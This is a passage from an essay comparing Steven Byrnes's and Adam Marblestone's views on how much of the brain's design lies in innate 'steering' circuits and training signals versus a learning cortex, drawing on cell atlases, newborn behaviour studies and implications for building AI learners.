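Recent atlases of the mouse brain show how varied these neurons are. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4 million cells from the whole brain into 5,322 types based on gene activity. The hypothalamus and brainstem had the most types. The cerebral cortex had an intermediate number, although its volume is 4 to 15 times that of the other major structures and the team sampled far more of its cells. The team counted 517 types of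 excitatory neuron in the cortex and hippocampus together and 1,431 in the brainstem, although the brainstem figure also includes neurons that release serotonin or dopamine.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, sampled 92 places in the brain and found 4,998 cell types. The midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the lower brainstem. Of the types they could map to a location, 60% were confined to three or fewer of the brain's many small structures.

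The human brain seems to follow a similar pattern. *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022* describes a human atlas, based on more than 3.3 million cells from three adults, that includes an unusually diverse group called "splatter neurons". According to *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain*, these neurons are most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain and least common in the telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex.

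The number of cell types in a structure is only a rough guide to how much design it contains. Yao and colleagues found that types in the hypothalamus and brainstem are more alike than those in the cortex, so each one may need fewer additional instructions. They also found more types in a single cortical area than in many individual nuclei. But much of the cortex's rich mixture of cells recurs from one area to the next, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem have many small nuclei, each with its own mixture. Specifying one nucleus would therefore leave most of the design of these regions unspecified.

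### Learning and steering

In *Two subsystems*, the next post in his series, Byrnes divides the brain by whether a structure "learns from scratch", meaning it is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only by learning. His *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the striatum (the largest part of the basal ganglia) and much of the amygdala. It makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. His *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which work from birth.

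In Byrnes's account, a cortex that learns from scratch is not a blank slate, because the genome supplies its learning rules, its large-scale connections and settings such as how fast each area learns. Learning from scratch also doesn't require a single algorithm. Byrnes says the cortex would still qualify if it had 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, though he believes it has roughly one.

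The steering subsystem produces some behaviour directly, which is safer than learning it when an animal has to do something from birth or when a single mistake could be disastrous. It also sends training signals, including rewards, to the learning subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain how animals with similar cortex can behave differently. A human brainstem might reward the cortex for gaining social status, while a squirrel's rewards it for burying nuts.

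Each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses. A dark shape that grows quickly overhead may be a bird of prey, and mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from it. Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have attached this reaction to neurons in the visual cortex. If the visual cortex learns its categories from experience, the genome can't specify which neurons will represent an approaching bird, or whether any will. The superior colliculus, whose circuits are largely innate, can detect the shape without that learning. But recognising a particular tree or a colleague's face requires the cortex.

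### From a flinch to the idea of a spider

Sutskever was puzzled by how inborn circuits could make people care about something as abstract as social standing if those circuits detect only crude cues. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. In his interview with Patel, Marblestone explains the idea with the example of spiders.

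Suppose that an inborn circuit makes a child flinch whenever something small and dark runs towards her. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and tries to predict the flinch. For simplicity, suppose the cortex has already learned to recognise spiders, the garden shed and the bathroom, and that each has one connection to the predictor. The prediction is the sum of the active connections. After each event, every active connection changes by:

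0.5 × (flinch − prediction)

where the flinch is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Spider connection | Shed connection | Bathroom connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A spider runs at her in the shed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| She visits the shed and sees no spider | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A spider runs at her in the bathroom | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
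| She visits the bathroom and sees no spider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Now somebody tells the child that there is a spider on her back. The inborn circuit has detected nothing, but the word "spider" activates the cortical neurons that represent spiders, and the prediction rises to 0.75. The steering subsystem can respond to that prediction, so she may shudder. The genome needed to specify only a crude detector, a predictor and a learning rule, not the word "spider" or the location of those neurons.

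The inborn circuit must be able to override the predictor at least some of the time. Otherwise, a prediction could cause a flinch, the flinch would count as proof that the prediction was right, and the child would never unlearn a false alarm.

Marblestone applies the same idea to shame. Humans evolved before there were podcasts or famous scientists, but he says he would be embarrassed to misdescribe a well-known researcher's theory on Patel's show. An inborn circuit might detect crude signs of friendliness or status in faces and voices, and a predictor could then link the circuit's response to whatever the cortex has learned about scientists. This is a plausible answer to Sutskever's question, but it requires inborn cues that are simple enough for the steering subsystem to detect and reliable enough to train the predictor.

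In a 2025 essay for Asterisk magazine, Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that learned in a similar way. It began with a simple detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The cause is often a hand, so the model learned to recognise hands from these events. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so recognising hands then helped the model learn to judge which way a person is looking. The model shows that crude cues can train more sophisticated concepts, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way.

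A songbird's brain generates its own training signal. A young bird memorises an adult's song and practises it thousands of times. Neurons that release dopamine change their firing according to whether a note comes out better or worse than expected, so the signal depends on the song the bird memorised. It also depends on the situation, and becomes much weaker when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of the mushroom body, so even a small brain can have many separate training signals.

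### What newborns can do

Innate behaviour shows that evolution gives animals more than an ability to learn, but it's often hard to tell which part of the brain produces a given behaviour. For example, a foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, but much of the stepping pattern comes from the spinal cord and brainstem. In 1966 Mark Shik, Fyodor Severin and Grigori Orlovsky disconnected the cortex in cats and made them walk on a treadmill by stimulating a region of the midbrain.

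A foal is also much more mature at birth than a human baby. In 2009 Martin Garwicz and colleagues compared 24 species of mammal and found that adult brain mass accounted for 94% of the variation in the time from conception to walking. Humans fit the trend. A newborn foal has had a long time in the womb for its nervous system to grow and for its early movements to refine its circuits, so walking soon after birth doesn't prove that learning played no part.

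Mice that have never seen a bird will freeze or run for shelter when a dark disc expands above them, as Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister reported in 2013. This is strong evidence of an inborn reaction. But the most famous example of predator recognition turned out to depend on learning. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen moved a cardboard shape above young birds. It looked like a hawk when it moved one way and a goose when it moved the other, and turkeys seemed more afraid of the hawk. Wolfgang Schleidt later found that turkeys reacted most to whichever shape they had seen least often, because they had learned to ignore the familiar one.

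Newly hatched chicks show more clearly how an inborn preference and learning can work together. They tend to approach things with a head and neck like a hen's, and they learn to follow a particular object seen early in life. In 1984 Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe damaged a part of the forebrain important for this learning. Chicks that had learned to follow a red box largely lost their preference for it, but those that had learned to follow a stuffed hen were much less affected. The inborn preference for hens evidently depends on another part of the brain.

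In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson similarly proposed that structures below the cortex direct a baby's attention to faces, which gives the cortex the images it needs to learn what faces look like. Newborns less than an hour old turn their eyes and head further to follow a simple face pattern than one with scrambled features. The starting bias may be simpler than a face detector, since Francesca Simion and colleagues found that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, whether or not they resemble a face.

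Other apparent preferences have different explanations. Newborns prefer their mother's voice, but they heard it in the womb. Many books report that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, but Byrnes notes that babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

The best evidence that newborn behaviour needs little cortex comes from babies with hydranencephaly, who lack most of both cerebral hemispheres. They can suck, cry and move much like other newborns, and doctors sometimes don't notice the condition for weeks. This fits Byrnes's view that inborn behaviour comes mainly from the steering subsystem, but it doesn't rule out built-in programs in the cortex that start working later in childhood, just as the genes that control puberty take effect years after birth.

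The visual cortex is a harder case for Byrnes. Hubel and Wiesel found neurons selective for the angle of an edge in kittens that had no experience of seeing. Waves of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open may train the cortex, and Byrnes would accept that as learning. But if learning can begin before birth, using signals the brain creates for itself, it's difficult to design an experiment that would distinguish a learned circuit from an inborn one. So the claim that the whole cortex learns from scratch is plausible but hard to refute.

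### Design complexity in the training signals

Marblestone thinks researchers have paid too little attention to the brain's training signals. Engineers usually give an artificial neural network one mathematically simple goal, such as predicting the next word. He suspects that the brain evolved many goals for its different parts, and that these switch on at different stages of development. Together they would act like a curriculum, encoding what an animal needs to learn and in what order. In his essay he cites the variety of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem as support.

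If he is right, the cortex could run a simple algorithm while much of the brain's design lies outside the cortex. That would weaken the inference that a comparable mind is easy to design, because designers would have to find the training signals as well as the algorithm. The training signals would still have to fit in the genome, so the claim that the brain's design has a short description would still hold.

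The cell atlases make this plausible but don't establish it. Many neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem control breathing, hormones, digestion or reflexes and may have nothing to do with training the cortex. To show that design effort went into training signals, researchers would have to find out which of these cell types send signals to the learning subsystem and how each one affects learning. Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's theory isn't fully worked out and says testing it would require very large brain-mapping projects.

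Marblestone's position also doesn't depend on a uniform cortex, because training signals could be equally complicated whether the cortex has one learning algorithm or several. The *Asterisk* essay presents the idea of a uniform cortex favourably, but when Patel asked Marblestone whether the cortex has a universal learning algorithm, he replied, "This is a huge question and we don't know."

### How many drives a learner needs

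Byrnes is more optimistic about building a capable learner. He accepts that the steering subsystem is complicated but thinks engineers could leave out most of it. They would have to include whatever makes general learning possible, which might include curiosity, a tendency to pay attention to people and language, and signals that help set up the learning subsystem. They could omit hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and, he argues, all the social instincts.

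Curiosity is on Byrnes's list because rewards can be too rare to learn from. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so programs that learned only from the score made almost no progress. They did much better when researchers also rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. But a program that seeks surprises can get stuck in front of a screen of random images, because it can never predict the next one. Byrnes gives a similar example of a machine that studies the shapes of clouds forever and ignores people. An inborn interest in speech could prevent this, and he notes that software can already detect speech easily.

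Byrnes also separates what a circuit does from how it does it. His example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is the rhythm circuit in a crab's stomach. Biologists have struggled for decades to explain how its few dozen neurons work together, but a programmer can produce a rhythm in one line of code. He thinks programmers can also reproduce what the neocortex does without copying its circuits, since each part should contribute to learning, prediction or choice in some way that people can understand. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. An instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, so it would be useful on average without following any simple rule.

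His main evidence that most drives are unnecessary comes from people who lack some of them or have unusual versions. He mentions high-functioning sociopaths, people with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman known as SM, who feels little fear because disease destroyed her amygdala. All of them can have general intelligence. This is good evidence that none of the drives they lack is essential on its own, but weaker evidence that a learner could do without nearly all drives, because each of these people still has most of the usual ones and grew up among others who had them.

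Large language models are stronger evidence for Byrnes. They have learned a wide range of skills without hunger, pain or a wish for status, and the first and longest stage of their training has one simple goal. But they learned from text written by people who had all these drives, and that text reflects what people find worth noticing. The models also needed far more language than a child does. Complex training signals may therefore be unnecessary for broad ability but important for learning from little data, which is the advantage Marblestone hopes such signals will explain.

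Byrnes doesn't claim to know which drives are essential. He thinks a competent researcher might find a workable set after a few attempts, or might find the problem extremely hard. His argument also concerns a machine's abilities, not its motives. He thinks that social instincts underlie people's desire to behave ethically, that nobody yet knows how the brain implements them, and that a capable machine without them could be dangerous. Engineers might therefore be able to leave out most of the steering subsystem if they only want a machine to match human abilities, but a machine that also cared about other people might need many of the parts that are hardest to understand.
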